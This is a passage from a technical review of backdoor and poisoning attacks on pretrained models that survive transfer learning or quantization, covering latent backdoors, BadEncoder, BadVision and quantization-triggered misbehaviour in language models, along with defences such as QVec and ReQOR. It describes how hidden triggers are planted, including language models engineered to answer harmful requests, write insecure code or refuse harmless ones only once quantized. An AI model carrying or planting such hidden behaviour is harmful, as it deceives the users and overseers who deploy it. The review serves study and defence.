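The attacker needs a clean teacher, some pictures of the target class and a larger set of similar pictures from other classes. Yao and colleagues first replaced the teacher's last layer with a temporary one that included the target class, and retrained the teacher on both sets of pictures. They then computed a trigger, a small square coloured so that adding it to other pictures moved their features as close as possible to those of the target class. Next they adjusted the teacher's weights to close most of the remaining distance. Finally they put the original last layer back, which left the teacher with only its original classes. The attacker then publishes the teacher with advice on which layers to freeze.

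The weight adjustment minimises

J = ℓ(y, F(x)) + λ D(F_k(x + trigger), φ)

The first term is the ordinary training loss, which is small when the network F gives picture x its true class y. In the second term, F_k is the output of layer k, φ is the average of that output over the attacker's pictures of the target class, and D is the mean squared difference between the two. The weight of the second term is λ.

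Both terms are necessary. A network could make D zero by giving every picture the same features, but it would then be useless as a classifier. The ordinary loss prevents this by requiring the network to distinguish the classes. Training with both terms produces a teacher whose features distinguish clean pictures normally and move to φ when the trigger is present.

### What Lemma 1 assumes

Yao and colleagues state as a lemma that the latent backdoor will become a working one "with a high probability" if the builder freezes at least the first k layers and the student has the target class. Their short proof applies the equal-features argument at layer k, where triggered pictures and real pictures of the target class give nearly the same output. They conclude that an accurate student will assign triggered pictures to the target class with the same probability.

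The part about frozen layers is sound. The lemma applies only when layers are frozen, and in one of the paper's tests the attack failed completely when the builder retrained a layer earlier than k.

The lemma's claim about accuracy is looser. A student with 65 equally common classes could be 98% accurate and still misclassify every picture of the target class. Also, if all triggered pictures have features close to φ, the student should assign nearly all of them to the same class, so the success rate should be close to either 0 or 100%. The traffic-sign student classified 85.6% of clean pictures correctly but assigned 100% of triggered ones to the target class, which fits this better than it fits "the same probability". The lemma's wording makes more sense as a claim about many possible target classes, most of which an accurate student will recognise.

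The attack requires the student to assign φ itself to the target class. A linear head will do this if it correctly classifies all the pictures whose features the attacker averaged, because the target's lead over any other class at φ is the average of its leads on those pictures, which are all positive. If more than one layer is retrained, this is no longer guaranteed, but it is still likely if the pictures' features lie close together. Triggered features must also be close enough to φ that the student assigns them to the same class, which depends on how well the attacker's training went.

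### Digits, traffic signs, faces and irises

Yao and colleagues tested the attack on four tasks. For digits, the teacher was trained on 0 to 4 and the student on 5 to 9. For traffic signs, the teacher was trained on German signs and the student on American ones. The other two tasks used VGG-Face, a face-recognition network, as the teacher. One student learned to recognise 65 public figures, and the other learned to identify 520 people by their irises.

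| Student's task | Frozen layers | Target pictures | Attack success | Clean accuracy | Clean accuracy with a clean teacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | 3 of 4 | 45 | 96.6% | 97.3% | 96.0% |
| Traffic signs | 6 of 8 | 50 | 100% | 85.6% | 84.7% |
| Faces | 14 of 16 | 45 | 100% | 91.8% | 97.4% |
| Irises | 15 of 16 | 3 | 100% | 90.8% | 90.4% |

Attack success here is the share of triggered pictures that the student assigns to the target class. These pictures came from the attacker's data, so the digit student, for example, was tested on 0s to 4s. None of them belonged to the target class, so correct classifications could not inflate the rate. Yao and colleagues report that triggered pictures from the student's own test set gave matching results.

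They describe clean accuracy as comparable to that of students with a clean teacher. This is fair for three of the tasks, but in the face student, the error rate on clean pictures rose from 2.6% to 8.2%. Planting the backdoor one layer later, and freezing that layer too, reduced this increase from 5.6 to 3.4 percentage points. A builder who tried several teachers might notice the difference, but one who had only the compromised teacher would have nothing to compare it with.

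With one picture of the target class, average success fell to 46.6% for digits, 70.1% for traffic signs, 78.6% for irises and 92.4% for faces. The digit figure is weaker than it looks, because a student with five classes might assign about a fifth of the pictures to the target anyway. Yao and colleagues suggest the larger networks did better because they have more freedom to adjust their features.

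Four pictures of each of 31 other people were enough for the attack on the face student to reach 100% success, and two of each gave 93.1%.

The choice of trigger mattered much more. Yao and colleagues tried 100 random patterns in place of the computed trigger, and success stayed below 20% on traffic signs, the task for which they report results. A computed trigger already moves the features part of the way, which leaves less for the weight adjustment to do. It might therefore also have some effect on a student of a clean teacher. Yao and colleagues did not report that control, so their figures don't show how much of the success came from the altered weights.

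The attack also failed when aimed at early layers. The earliest layer that worked well was the last convolutional layer or the first fully connected one, depending on the network. Earlier layers output far more numbers, about 25,000 in VGG-Face, and the adjustment often failed to bring so many close to their target values. Yao and colleagues think an attacker with more data and computing power might succeed there, so these failures don't prove that early layers are safe.

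The attacker's target pictures need only loosely resemble the student's training data. In the earlier tests, both came from the same collection, but in three further tests they came from different sources. With 16 smartphone photographs of American stop signs, the attack again succeeded 100% of the time. With five iris pictures cropped from online headshots, and a student trained on eight volunteers' phone photographs, it succeeded 90.8% of the time. For politicians, the attacker used ten low-resolution headshots of one target while the student learned from video frames, and the success rate was 99.8%. With only one picture, the average success rates were 67.1%, 77.1% and 90.0% respectively.

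### One chosen input instead of a pattern

*Model-Reuse Attacks on Deep Learning Systems* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2018) showed that an attacker could choose the student's answer without adding any pattern to the input. The trigger is one particular input, such as a photograph of the attacker's face or one patient's skin image. The attacker picks a reference input from the desired class and changes a small share of the teacher's weights so that the trigger's features resemble the reference's. The attacker selects weights that strongly affect the trigger's features but hardly affect the reference's, aiming to leave other inputs unaffected too.

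This makes the attack much narrower than a latent backdoor. It works for one face, with some tolerance for noise and blur, whereas a latent backdoor works for anybody who carries the trigger. The two attacks' success rates therefore measure different things. Ji and colleagues chose 100 inputs for each task and counted how many the student assigned to the desired class.

| Student's task | Chosen inputs that got the desired class | Loss of clean accuracy |
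|---|---|---|
| Three kinds of skin disease | 98% | 0.3 points |
| Spoken digits | 96% | 0.6 points |
| Faces of 500 people | 97% | 0.3 points |

They also altered one of three image networks in a system that predicts the angle of a car's steering wheel. The squared error was 0.22 on the chosen scenes, compared with an average of 0.018 for the unaltered system on ordinary scenes. This attack only had to make the predicted angle wrong, not produce a particular angle.

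The builder trained every layer of most of these students, for up to 500 passes through the data, and the planted behaviour survived. The clean training data probably contained nothing close enough to the chosen input to undo the change. In the one test that trained only the head, which used spoken digits, the attack worked every time, but the student's clean accuracy was about 12 points lower than with full fine-tuning. Ji and colleagues concluded that freezing might not be viable for builders and left it out of their other tests.

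The position of the altered weights also mattered here. In the speech network, changes to early layers reduced accuracy more and succeeded less often, while fine-tuning easily erased changes to the last copied layer, so the layers in between worked best. An attacker has to avoid both ends of the network if the student trains everything, but only the beginning if the attack is a latent backdoor in frozen layers.

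Ji and colleagues also changed the design of the student's head, which the attacker does not control. In the skin task, success ranged from 80% to 99% across three alternative designs, and 73% of the altered teachers worked with all three. Their explanation is that most heads are simple and respond almost linearly to features, so moving an input's features towards the target class also moves its scores in that direction.

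### Medical signals

Wang, Nepal and colleagues (2020), in *Backdoor Attacks against Transfer Learning with Pre-trained Deep Learning Models*, returned to triggers that work on many inputs and extended them to medical data. They attacked models that recognise faces, tumours in brain scans and irregular heartbeats in electrocardiograms. For electrocardiograms, the trigger could be a short wave added to the signal. The attack picks neurons that activate fairly weakly on clean inputs and change little in retraining. It then computes a trigger that activates them strongly and adjusts the later weights so that this activation leads to the target class.

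The models assigned the target class to between 91.3% and 96.8% of triggered inputs from the collections used to train them, and to between 98.4% and 100% of those from outside data. The abstract also reports clean accuracies of 98.4% and 97.2%, but these are relative to the original models. The altered face model's absolute accuracy was 74.2%, and that of the altered heartbeat model with the 97.2% figure was 78.2%.

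Wang and colleagues' results provide less evidence than those of Yao and colleagues about classes that a student adds, because their attack sends triggered inputs to a class that the altered model already has, such as a normal heartbeat. Their attacker also has more access. One version can query the finished student and knows which layers the builder froze, and the other can interfere with the student's training as well. The paper's main contribution here is showing that such triggers also work on signals recorded over time.

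### Encoders trained without labels

Yao and colleagues started from a teacher that was already a classifier. Many current encoders have learned from unlabelled pictures, or from pictures with captions, and have no classes to begin with. BadEncoder, the attack in which Jia and colleagues used truck photographs, alters such an encoder directly. It needs a reference picture r of the target class and a set of unlabelled pictures x. With f for the clean encoder, f′ for the altered one and s for the similarity of two lists of features, the attack minimises the average of

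L = −s(f′(x + trigger), f′(r)) − λ₁ s(f′(r), f(r)) − λ₂ s(f′(x), f(x))

The first term pulls the features of triggered pictures towards those of the reference. The second keeps the reference's features where the clean encoder put them, so that a head trained later is likely to classify the reference correctly. The third keeps the features of ordinary pictures unchanged, so the encoder stays useful.

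Jia and colleagues removed the three terms one at a time. With all three in place, the attack using the first truck photograph succeeded 99.73% of the time in a student that recognised ten kinds of object. Success fell to 9.48% without the first term, about the same as for a clean encoder, and to 59.15% without the second. Removing the third term lowered clean accuracy from 76% to 50% and attack success to 9.09%, because the weaker student no longer recognised the reference picture.

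BadEncoder sent 95.0% to 99.7% of triggered pictures to the target class across six combinations of encoder and task. With clean encoders, the rate was 1.7% to 46.1%, with the high values on house numbers, where the target was the most common digit. The attack also worked on published encoders, with rates of at least 98.9% in students built on Google's ImageNet encoder and at least 99.3% in those built on OpenAI's CLIP. When CLIP classified pictures without a trained head, the rate was at least 99.8%. BadEncoder therefore worked both with and without a trained head, whereas the backdoors from some attacks on CLIP's training data worked without one but did not always affect a new head.

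These rates apply when the student classifies the reference photograph correctly, which it did for only one of the three truck photographs. An attacker who can't test the student doesn't know which photograph will work, but can use several. With all three photographs as references, the attack succeeded 99.24% of the time.

Jia and colleagues also compared BadEncoder with a latent backdoor, using Yao and colleagues' code and a single reference picture. The latent backdoor succeeded only 0.2% to 24.2% of the time, compared with about 99% for BadEncoder. On the ten kinds of object, its success rates were 9.6% and 12.8%, roughly the same as chance. Jia and colleagues attribute the difference to BadEncoder changing the encoder directly, while the latent backdoor works through a classifier built on top of it.

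The comparison is a hard test for latent backdoors, because the encoder was trained without labels and the attacker had one target picture instead of up to 50. But in Yao and colleagues' own tests with one picture, the average success rate ranged from 46.6% to 92.4%, so the method seems to depend heavily on the kind of teacher. Its near-perfect results do not show that it would work as well on every frozen encoder.

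### From a class to a whole description

A vision-language model writes an answer instead of choosing from a fixed list of classes. If the image encoder is frozen and gives every triggered picture the features of one target picture, the language model will answer any question as though it were looking at the target picture. The equal-features argument applies here too, with a language model in place of the head. (*LeVLJEPA* relies on the same fact for an honest purpose. Its tests freeze the encoder and the language model, so that accuracy depends only on the encoder's features and the small network between them.)

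Liu and Zhang tested this with an attack called BadVision. They altered the encoders of two vision-language models, LLaVA-1.5 and MiniGPT-4, which normally keep their encoders frozen. The trigger is noise over the whole picture, too faint for a person to notice. As in a latent backdoor, the attacker first computes a trigger that moves the clean encoder's features towards the target, then adjusts the encoder's weights to move them the rest of the way. In one example, LLaVA described a photograph of a bus as a painting of a smiling woman, possibly the Mona Lisa.

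Attacking a language model through its encoder is harder than attacking a classifier. A classifier head may need only a few hundred numbers from the encoder, whereas a language model can receive more than 40,000, which must contain all the details of the target picture. Liu and Zhang's main test used a picture of a cat on a carpet as the target and counted a success when the model's caption for a triggered picture mentioned that scene. The table gives the ranges over five collections of pictures.

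| Attack | LLaVA-1.5 (CLIP encoder) | MiniGPT-4 (EVA encoder) |
|---|---|---|
| Computed noise, clean encoder | 10–53% | 0–3% |
| BadEncoder | 0–4% | 99–100% |
| BadVision | 100% | 98–99% |

The first row is the kind of control that the latent-backdoor tests lacked. On LLaVA the noise alone worked up to half the time, so altering the encoder accounted for only part of the success there. On MiniGPT-4 the noise alone did almost nothing. BadEncoder worked on one encoder and failed on the other, where it also ruined performance on clean pictures.

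Liu and Zhang then measured the damage to LLaVA on eight benchmarks. Scores fell by an average of 1.4 points without the trigger, and the average relative error with it was 77.6%. On two of the benchmarks, the model still answered nearly 35% of questions correctly with the trigger, but more than a third of those questions had only two possible answers. It scored 54% on these, close to chance, and 14.7% on open-ended questions.

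The attack was developed with the 7-billion-parameter version of LLaVA. When the same altered encoder was used in the 13-billion-parameter version, with no further work, the attack's success rate was still 100%. Two rival attacks that alter the language model itself had to be retrained for the larger version.

### Other frozen parts

A frozen model can also be reused through visual prompt learning, in which the builder trains only a prompt, a fixed alteration applied to every input picture. *BadBone* (2026) presents a backdoor in the frozen model that passes to tasks built this way, with or without a chosen target class. The equal-features argument does not apply directly here, because the trained prompt changes the input before it reaches the frozen layers. The attacker has to plant a trigger that still works after an unknown prompt has altered the picture. *BadBone* uses bi-level optimisation,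 in which one optimisation problem is nested inside another, presumably to allow for the builder's prompt training.

*Under the Skin* (2026) describes the reverse case, in which the image encoder is clean and frozen but the language model contains a backdoor triggered by a word such as "OpenAI". An attacker who cannot change either part works backwards through the encoder to find a picture whose features match those of the trigger word, and this picture activates the backdoor planted for text. A clean frozen encoder therefore does not protect the rest of the system, and its fixed weights make the picture easier to compute.

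### What the attacker has to know

The attacks require very different amounts of knowledge about the student.

| Attack | Examples the attacker needs | What the attacker must know or guess about the student |
|---|---|---|
| Ji and colleagues | The exact input to misclassify and one example of the target class | Its target class |
| Yao and colleagues | 1 to 50 pictures of the target class, and similar pictures from other classes | Its target class, its general kind of task and which layers stay frozen |
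| Wang and colleagues | Public data of a similar kind | Its target class and which layers stay frozen |
| Jia and colleagues | One target picture that the student will recognise, and unlabelled pictures | Its target class and that the encoder stays frozen |
| Liu and Zhang | One target picture and about 5,000 other pictures | That the encoder stays frozen |

None of these attackers needs the student's training data. The unlabelled pictures used in BadEncoder don't have to resemble the encoder's original training data either. When Jia and colleagues used photographs of food, the attack's success rate was between 84.8% and 98.2%, depending on the student's task.

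For a classifier, the attacker still has to guess a class that the builder will include. Planting several backdoors at once improves the odds, up to a point. In the politician test, success stayed close to 100% with up to three targets but fell to 60% with nine. Jia and colleagues planted backdoors for three different tasks in one encoder and reached success rates of 93.4%, 100% and 100%. With a vision-language model, the attacker can choose any picture as the target, so they don't have to guess a class.

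The assumption about freezing is harder to avoid, because builders can ignore the attacker's advice on which layers to freeze. Jin and colleagues consider it restrictive and designed their own attack for students whose builders retrain every layer.

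## Do faults that appear only after quantization reach the student?

A latent backdoor works in a student at full precision, so a builder who knew the trigger could test for it before quantizing the model. Hong and colleagues planted faults that appear only after quantization. In their one transfer experiment, the student inherited the fault even though its last layer was new and had learned from clean data. It classified about 74% of test pictures correctly at full precision but only 20–24% after quantization.

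### Training a network to fail when rounded

The attacker takes a network that already works and trains it for about 20 more passes through the data. Write f for the network at full precision and f_b for the same network rounded to b bits. In the indiscriminate attack, which aims to ruin accuracy in general, training minimises

L = ℓ(f(x), y) + λ Σ_b (α − ℓ(f_b(x), y))²

where ℓ is the usual training loss, the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gives the correct class y. The first term keeps the full-precision network accurate. The second is smallest when the rounded network's loss equals α, which Hong and colleagues set to 5. That corresponds to a probability of e⁻⁵, or about 0.7%, for the correct class, while pure guessing among 200 classes would give it 0.5%. The sum covers four bit-widths, so the same weights have to work at full precision and fail at several lower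 ones.

Rounding to 8 bits changes each weight very little, but together these changes can ruin a network. Suppose a neuron multiplies 1,000 inputs, all equal to 1, by 1,000 weights and sums the results, and rounding moves each weight by at most 0.005. In a normal network, some weights move up and others down, and the total typically changes by about 0.09. If every weight moved in the same direction by nearly the maximum, the total would change by almost 5. An attacker can't control how the user's software rounds, but can choose weights whose rounding errors add up in a harmful way.

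The study's controls fit this explanation. When Hong and colleagues added random noise to the weights of AlexNet, an older image network, quantization lowered its accuracy by at most about 13 points. They also trained AlexNet to be sensitive to weight changes in general, and it still scored 82.4% at 8 bits, compared with 22.3% under the attack.

The teachers in the transfer test were ResNet-18 networks trained on Tiny ImageNet, a collection of small photographs in 200 classes. The table shows how the indiscriminate attack affected such a teacher's accuracy.

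| Precision | Clean network | Attacked network |
|---|---|---|
| 32 bits | 57.5% | 56.8% |
| 8 bits | 57.4% | 8.9% |
| 6 bits | 57.3% | 4.8% |
| 4 bits | 44.5% | 6.0% |

At full precision the attacked network is only 0.7 points worse, which few users would notice. The collapse at 8 bits is obvious to anyone who measures it, but the attacker can make it less obvious by targeting one class. In a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, accuracy on the chosen class fell from 98.9% at full precision to zero at 8 bits, while accuracy on the other nine classes stayed at about 92%. A user who looked only at overall accuracy would see a drop from 92.5% to 83.2% and might blame ordinary rounding.

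### A backdoor that needs rounding

The backdoor version keeps the same first term and adds two others for pictures x_t that carry the trigger, a white square in the bottom right corner:

L = ℓ(f(x), y) + λ Σ_b [α ℓ(f(x_t), y) + β ℓ(f_b(x_t), t)]

The α term trains the full-precision network to ignore the square and give the true class y, while the β term trains the rounded network to give the target class t. Here are the results for ResNet-18 on Tiny ImageNet, next to those for an ordinary backdoor in the same kind of network. Success is the rate at which the network gives the target class.

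| Precision | Clean accuracy | Backdoor success | Success of an ordinary backdoor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32 bits | 55.8% | 22.1% | 99.4% |
| 8 bits | 53.7% | 94.2% | 99.4% |
| 4 bits | 49.1% | 98.8% | 4.2% |

The ordinary backdoor almost disappeared at 4 bits in this network, but in VGG16 its success rate was still 95.9%. Quantization can therefore remove one hidden behaviour and activate another.

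The 22.1% at full precision shows that the backdoor in ResNet-18, the architecture Hong and colleagues used for transfer, was already partly active before quantization. A network without a backdoor would assign about 0.5% of pictures to any one of 200 classes, and the attack stayed at that level at full precision in the three other networks they tested on this dataset.

An attacker can plant such a backdoor without supplying the whole teacher. Hong and colleagues also simulated federated learning, in which many participants train a shared model without pooling their data. With 5 malicious participants out of 100, the success rate at 4 bits rose from 20% to 81%.

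### Why the student's accuracy collapsed

For the transfer test, Hong and colleagues froze the layers copied from the compromised ResNet-18 and trained only a new last layer for CIFAR-10. They trained it for ten epochs on 10% of the training images.

| Student of | Accuracy at full precision | Accuracy after quantization |
|---|---|---|
| a clean teacher | not reported | 71% at 4 bits |
| a teacher with the indiscriminate attack | about 74% | 20–24% |

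Ordinary rounding can't explain the collapse, because the clean teacher's student kept 71% accuracy at 4 bits, where uncompromised networks usually lose the most accuracy.

The reason for the collapse is that frozen weights are the same in the student as in the teacher. With simple rounding, the result for each layer depends only on that layer's weights, so the student's frozen layers round to the same numbers as the teacher's. (Hong and colleagues also rounded the numbers that layers pass to one another, and the range for that rounding can depend on the student's data.) Write features_Q(x) for what the rounded layers output. The head learned from features(x), but in the quantized student it receives features_Q(x). With a linear head, and ignoring the rounding of the head itself, the lead of class a over class b changes by

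(w_a − w_b)·(features_Q(x) − features(x))

In an uncompromised network, the second bracket is usually small enough to leave most answers unchanged. The attacker trains the compromised network so that rounding does serious damage somewhere between the input and the old head's answer. The student's collapse shows that a large part of this damage was in the frozen layers, although much of it could in principle have been in the discarded head.

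The student lost almost as much accuracy as the teacher. The teacher kept about 15% of its above-chance accuracy at 8 bits and 10% at 4 bits, while the student kept between 16% and 22%. Changing the task and the head therefore gave little protection.

This result comes from one architecture and one pair of tasks, both involving small photographs of everyday things. It also depends on how the user quantizes the model. The attacker in the transfer test had prepared for quantization with one range per layer, and the student's builder quantized it that way. Many tools set a separate range for each filter instead. Hong and colleagues tried that finer method on a CIFAR-10 ResNet-18 whose attacker had prepared for one range per layer. The model kept 93.2% accuracy at 8 bits and failed only at 4 bits, where accuracy fell to 15.8%. A student quantized at 8 bits with separate ranges might also have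 avoided the fault. But an attacker can prepare for separate ranges too. That version of the attack reduced ResNet-18 to 10.2% at 8 bits with either method, although it was less reliable at some other bit-widths when the user set one range per layer.

### A trigger that leads to a different class

With the backdoored teacher, the student classified 70% of triggered CIFAR-10 pictures as class 2, bird, although the attacker's target was class 0, which the paper calls "cat". A tenth of CIFAR-10's test pictures are birds, so the student misclassified at least two-thirds of the other pictures as birds.

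The change of class is consistent with the three-feature example, since the new head decides which class the trigger's features receive. In CIFAR-10's usual numbering, class 2 is bird but class 0 is aeroplane, so the paper's "class 0 (cat)" probably refers to the teacher's classes in Tiny ImageNet, which include cats. CIFAR-10 also has a cat class, so the similarity in meaning between the teacher's and student's classes did not help the attacker here.

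This result is weaker evidence than the loss of accuracy. Hong and colleagues don't give the bit-width, the share of triggered pictures that the same student classified as birds at full precision, or the share for a quantized student of a clean teacher. The full-precision share matters most, because the teacher's backdoor was already partly active before quantization. The student reacted strongly to the trigger, but without that share one can't tell how much of the 70% appeared only after quantization.

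### Would it help to train the head on quantized features?

A builder who plans to quantize could round the frozen layers first and then train the head on their output, so that the head learns from the same features it receives in use. This should work well if rounding only shifts each class's features, because the head can learn their new positions. But if rounding gives pictures of different classes nearly the same features, no head can separate them.

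Hong and colleagues drew two-dimensional maps of the features just before the last layer in their CIFAR-10 networks. Rounding to 4 bits made the class clusters less distinct in the clean network and eliminated the separation between them in the network with the indiscriminate attack. The maps suggest that a head trained on quantized features would perform badly.

The maps don't settle the matter for students, because they show networks trained on CIFAR-10 itself, not frozen layers from Tiny ImageNet, and may not reveal differences that a linear head could use. The student's accuracy of 20–24% is also well above the 10% expected from guessing, even though its head was never trained on quantized features. Some information about the classes must therefore have survived, and a head trained on the quantized layers could probably use more of it. Hong and colleagues did not test this. Even if such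 a head failed to restore the accuracy, the builder would see poor results during training and could reject the teacher.

Training the head on quantized features would probably do little against the backdoor. Rounding the backdoored network produced no obvious change in its map of clean pictures, so a head trained on its quantized features should reach normal accuracy. The trigger would still alter those features, and the head could not learn to ignore it because the builder's data would still contain no triggered pictures.

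### Retraining every layer

Hong and colleagues also fine-tuned every layer of their compromised CIFAR-10 networks on a small part of the original training data. They averaged the results over ten runs.

| ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 | Accuracy under the indiscriminate attack | After full fine-tuning | Backdoor success | After full fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 bits | 10.0% | 93.4% | 99.2% | 11.0% |
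| 4 bits | 10.0% | 85.7% | 100% | 10.3% |

Full fine-tuning removed both faults. It restored accuracy to about that of a clean network, and even a classifier without a backdoor would assign about 10% of pictures to the target class. Adding random noise of the same size as the rounding changes was much less effective. It restored accuracy to 92% at 8 bits but only to 13.1% at 4 bits, and the backdoor still worked on 97.8% of triggered pictures at 8 bits.

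Hong and colleagues suggest that the attack pushes a network into an unstable region and that fine-tuning pulls it back. In the example of the neuron with 1,000 weights, harmful rounding errors add up only if many weights have particular values relative to the rounding steps, and training changes those values. Frozen weights don't change, so their rounding errors stay as the attacker arranged them.

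Retraining only the last layer did not remove the fault in a student with a new task, while retraining every layer removed it in a network that kept its old task. Hong and colleagues did not test retraining more than the last layer but less than the whole network, or full fine-tuning of a student. Their experiments therefore don't fully support the paper's conclusion that a defender has to retrain the entire model.

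### Language models

Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2024), in *Exploiting LLM Quantization*, extended this kind of attack to language models. Their method has three steps.

1. The attacker fine-tunes a model until it misbehaves both at full precision and after rounding.
2. For each weight, the attacker calculates the interval of values that round to the same number. With steps of 0.01, for instance, everything between 0.075 and 0.085 rounds to 0.08.
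3. The attacker trains the full-precision model to behave well again. Whenever a weight leaves its interval, the training procedure moves it back to the edge.

The finished model behaves well at full precision but is certain to round to the misbehaving model from the first step. To attack several quantization methods at once, the attacker keeps each weight where the methods' intervals overlap.

| Model and behaviour | Full precision | Quantized |
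|---|---|---|
| StarCoder-3B writes code without the tested vulnerabilities | 82.6% | 2.8% (8 bits) |
| Phi-2 writes code without the tested vulnerabilities | 98.0% | 18.5% (8 bits) |
| Gemma-2B refuses harmless requests | 0.73% | 39.1% (4 bits) |
| Gemma-2B mentions McDonald's in its answers | 0.13% | 74.7% (4 bits) |

The original StarCoder-3B wrote secure code in 70.5% of these tests, so at full precision the attacked version looked safer than the original, which could attract users.

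These experiments quantize the attacked model without retraining it for another task. But if a builder freezes its layers and later applies one of the targeted quantization methods, every frozen weight is still within its interval, so the layers round to the attacker's version. It is less clear how the resulting features would affect a new head's output, because the planted behaviours concern the text the model generates, and a classifier built on its features outputs labels instead.

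Later attacks worked on more quantization methods. *Mind the Gap* (Egashira, Staab and colleagues, 2025) attacked nine formats of GGUF, a family widely used to run language models on personal computers. Some of these formats choose their rounding by minimising an error, so the attacker can't calculate the intervals directly. *Mind the Gap* estimates them from the differences between the full-precision and rounded weights. For insecure code, the gap between a model's full-precision and quantized versions reached 88.7 points.

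*Widening the Gap* uses a different trick, which also works on GPTQ and AWQ, two popular methods that use sample data to choose how to round weights. The attacker inserts a few very large weights. If the largest weight in a block is 1.27, simple 4-bit rounding turns everything below about 0.09 into zero. If the attacker adds a weight of 12.7, that threshold rises to about 0.9. Neither paper's abstract mentions a test on a retrained model.

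Neither of two further attacks from 2026 fills that gap. *Adversarial Contrastive Learning for LLM Quantization Attacks* (2026) assumes that users quantize the downloaded model directly. Dardini, Stanzione and colleagues (2026), in *Quantization-Triggered Backdoors in Language Models*, attacked translation models, which after quantization swapped friend and foe in up to 85.02% of test messages. Whether the attack persisted under a different quantization method depended on the method and the model, not simply on the number of bits. This tested different rounding, whereas producing a student would also involve new training. Li, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Hijacking a Trusted LLM in Real-World Quantized Deployments*, describe the reverse case, in which the frozen base model is uncompromised and a downloaded LoRA adapter misbehaves once the user quantizes the base.

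### Fine-tuning a compromised language model

Dong, Li and Guo (2025), in *Durable Quantization Conditioned Misalignment Attack on Large Language Models*, tested what happens when a user trains an attacked model further. Their attack makes a chat model answer harmful requests after quantization while it still refuses them at full precision. To compare it with the 2024 method of Egashira and colleagues, they fine-tuned both attacked models on Alpaca, a collection of ordinary instructions and answers. The table shows the share of harmful requests for which each attack succeeded in the 8-bit version of one small model, InternLM2-Chat-1.8B.

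| Passes through the Alpaca data | 2024 method | Dong and colleagues' method |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 94% | 92% |
| 1 | 44% | 78% |
| 2 | 14% | 24% |
| 3 | 8% | 23% |
| 5 | 8% | 11% |

Ordinary fine-tuning weakened both attacks, as it had in the image networks. The newer method survived longer, but after five passes its advantage was only three points. In a separate comparison, fine-tuning on Alpaca reduced success to 29% for the 2024 method and 65% for the newer one. Both figures fall between the rates after one and two passes, so the newer method's large advantage in that comparison probably reflects a short training run. A few more passes nearly remove the newer attack, so "durable" seems too strong a description.

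Dong and colleagues made the attack last longer by planting it only in weights that they expected a user's ordinary fine-tuning to leave almost untouched. To find these weights, they fine-tuned the same starting model once on harmless examples and once on harmful ones, then selected the weights that changed much more in the harmful run. When a builder freezes layers, the attacker doesn't need to search for such weights, because none of the frozen weights change.

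This is the closest these language-model studies come to testing a student, but it still falls some way short. The fine-tuned models remained chat models with the same general purpose, and Dong and colleagues did not freeze the compromised layers under a new head.

### Defences that change the rounding

If rounding errors cause the fault, a builder might be able to disturb them without retraining the frozen layers. The simplest way is to add random noise to the weights before quantization. Egashira and colleagues tried this on their attacked Phi-2 model. Noise with a standard deviation of 0.001 raised the share of secure code at 8 bits from 18.5% to 97.5% without harming the model's coding ability, but ten times as much noise reduced its score on a coding test from 43.6% to 13.8%.

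Hong and colleagues had much less success with noise in their image networks. This may be because the language-model attack relies on each weight staying in its interval, so noise that pushes many weights out of their intervals disrupts it. The image attack trained the rounded network to misbehave at several bit-widths at once, which may have made the fault less sensitive to the details of rounding.

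A more targeted defence, called QVec, comes from Yang, Tsai and Yu (2026), in *Quantization as a Malicious Task*. It rounds the weights W once, measures the change δ = Q(W) − W, moves the original weights the opposite way, and rounds them again:

W′ = W − αδ

For example, with rounding steps of 0.01, a weight of 0.083 rounds to 0.08, so δ is −0.003. With α = 1, QVec moves the weight to 0.086, which rounds to 0.09. This reverses the direction of the rounding error, and if it happens to many weights, the errors no longer add up as the attacker intended. The drawback is a larger error, since the rounded weight is now 0.007 from the original instead of 0.003.

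Yang and colleagues report that QVec reduced backdoor success to nearly zero in image classifiers attacked with Hong and colleagues' method. Their results don't cover students, because they quantized the attacked classifiers directly and exclude large-scale fine-tuning after quantization from the method's scope. They compared QVec with two earlier image-classifier defences: EFRAP, which changes whether some weights round up or down, and a method that corrects the numbers passed between layers. They mention no student tests when describing these defences either.

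*ReQOR* (Seo, Park and Park, 2026) compares several defences on language models. The table shows its results for Gemma-2-2B under the contrastive-learning attack. The first two columns cover separate attacks, one that makes the model answer harmful requests and one that makes it refuse harmless ones. The last column gives the change in points on MMLU, a general-knowledge test, relative to the quantized model with no defence.

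| Defence | Answers harmful requests | Refuses harmless requests | Change on MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 91.7% | 100% | – |
| Random noise (0.001) | 0.0% | 0.4% | −2.7 |
| QVec | 0.0% | 4.4% | −11.4 |
| QuantGuard | 63.0% | 0.4% | −0.3 |
| FlipGuard | 0.0% | 33.1% | −2.7 |
| ReQOR | 0.0% | 0.2% | +0.9 |

QuantGuard searches for better rounding decisions, and FlipGuard changes the weights with the largest rounding errors. QuantGuard's 63.0% is unusually bad; it kept the same attack below 1% on the three other models. Noise did surprisingly well for such a simple method, but the user has to choose the right amount without knowing what the attack does. Seo and colleagues found that the existing defences largely failed against the attack that inserts very large weights, while ReQOR still worked.

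ReQOR corrects the layers' outputs without changing the rounded weights. It runs the quantized model on ordinary inputs and, at each linear layer, applies both the original weights W and the rounded weights Q(W) to the same input z. It then finds the directions in which the two outputs, Wz and Q(W)z, differ most, and adds a small correction that restores the original output along those directions. Correcting 32 directions per layer takes about 3.2% more memory.

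This approach looks well suited to a student with frozen layers. ReQOR requires only the teacher's full-precision weights and some clean data, which the builder has, and its correction brings the rounded layers' features closer to those the head was trained on. But Seo and colleagues tested it on language models without retraining them for a new task. It would also do nothing about a backdoor already active at full precision, because it corrects the rounded layers to match the full-precision ones.

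We can't simply rely on defences against ordinary backdoors to handle faults that appear only after quantization. *Quantization Blindspots* (2025) tested such defences on quantized models and found that quantization affected the defences differently depending on the dataset.

A builder could also choose finer rounding. Evans and Tanner (2026), in *Theory of Minimal Weight Perturbations in Deep Networks*, prove that a change to the weights can alter a network's answer only if

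γ ≤ √2 · L · ‖Δθ‖

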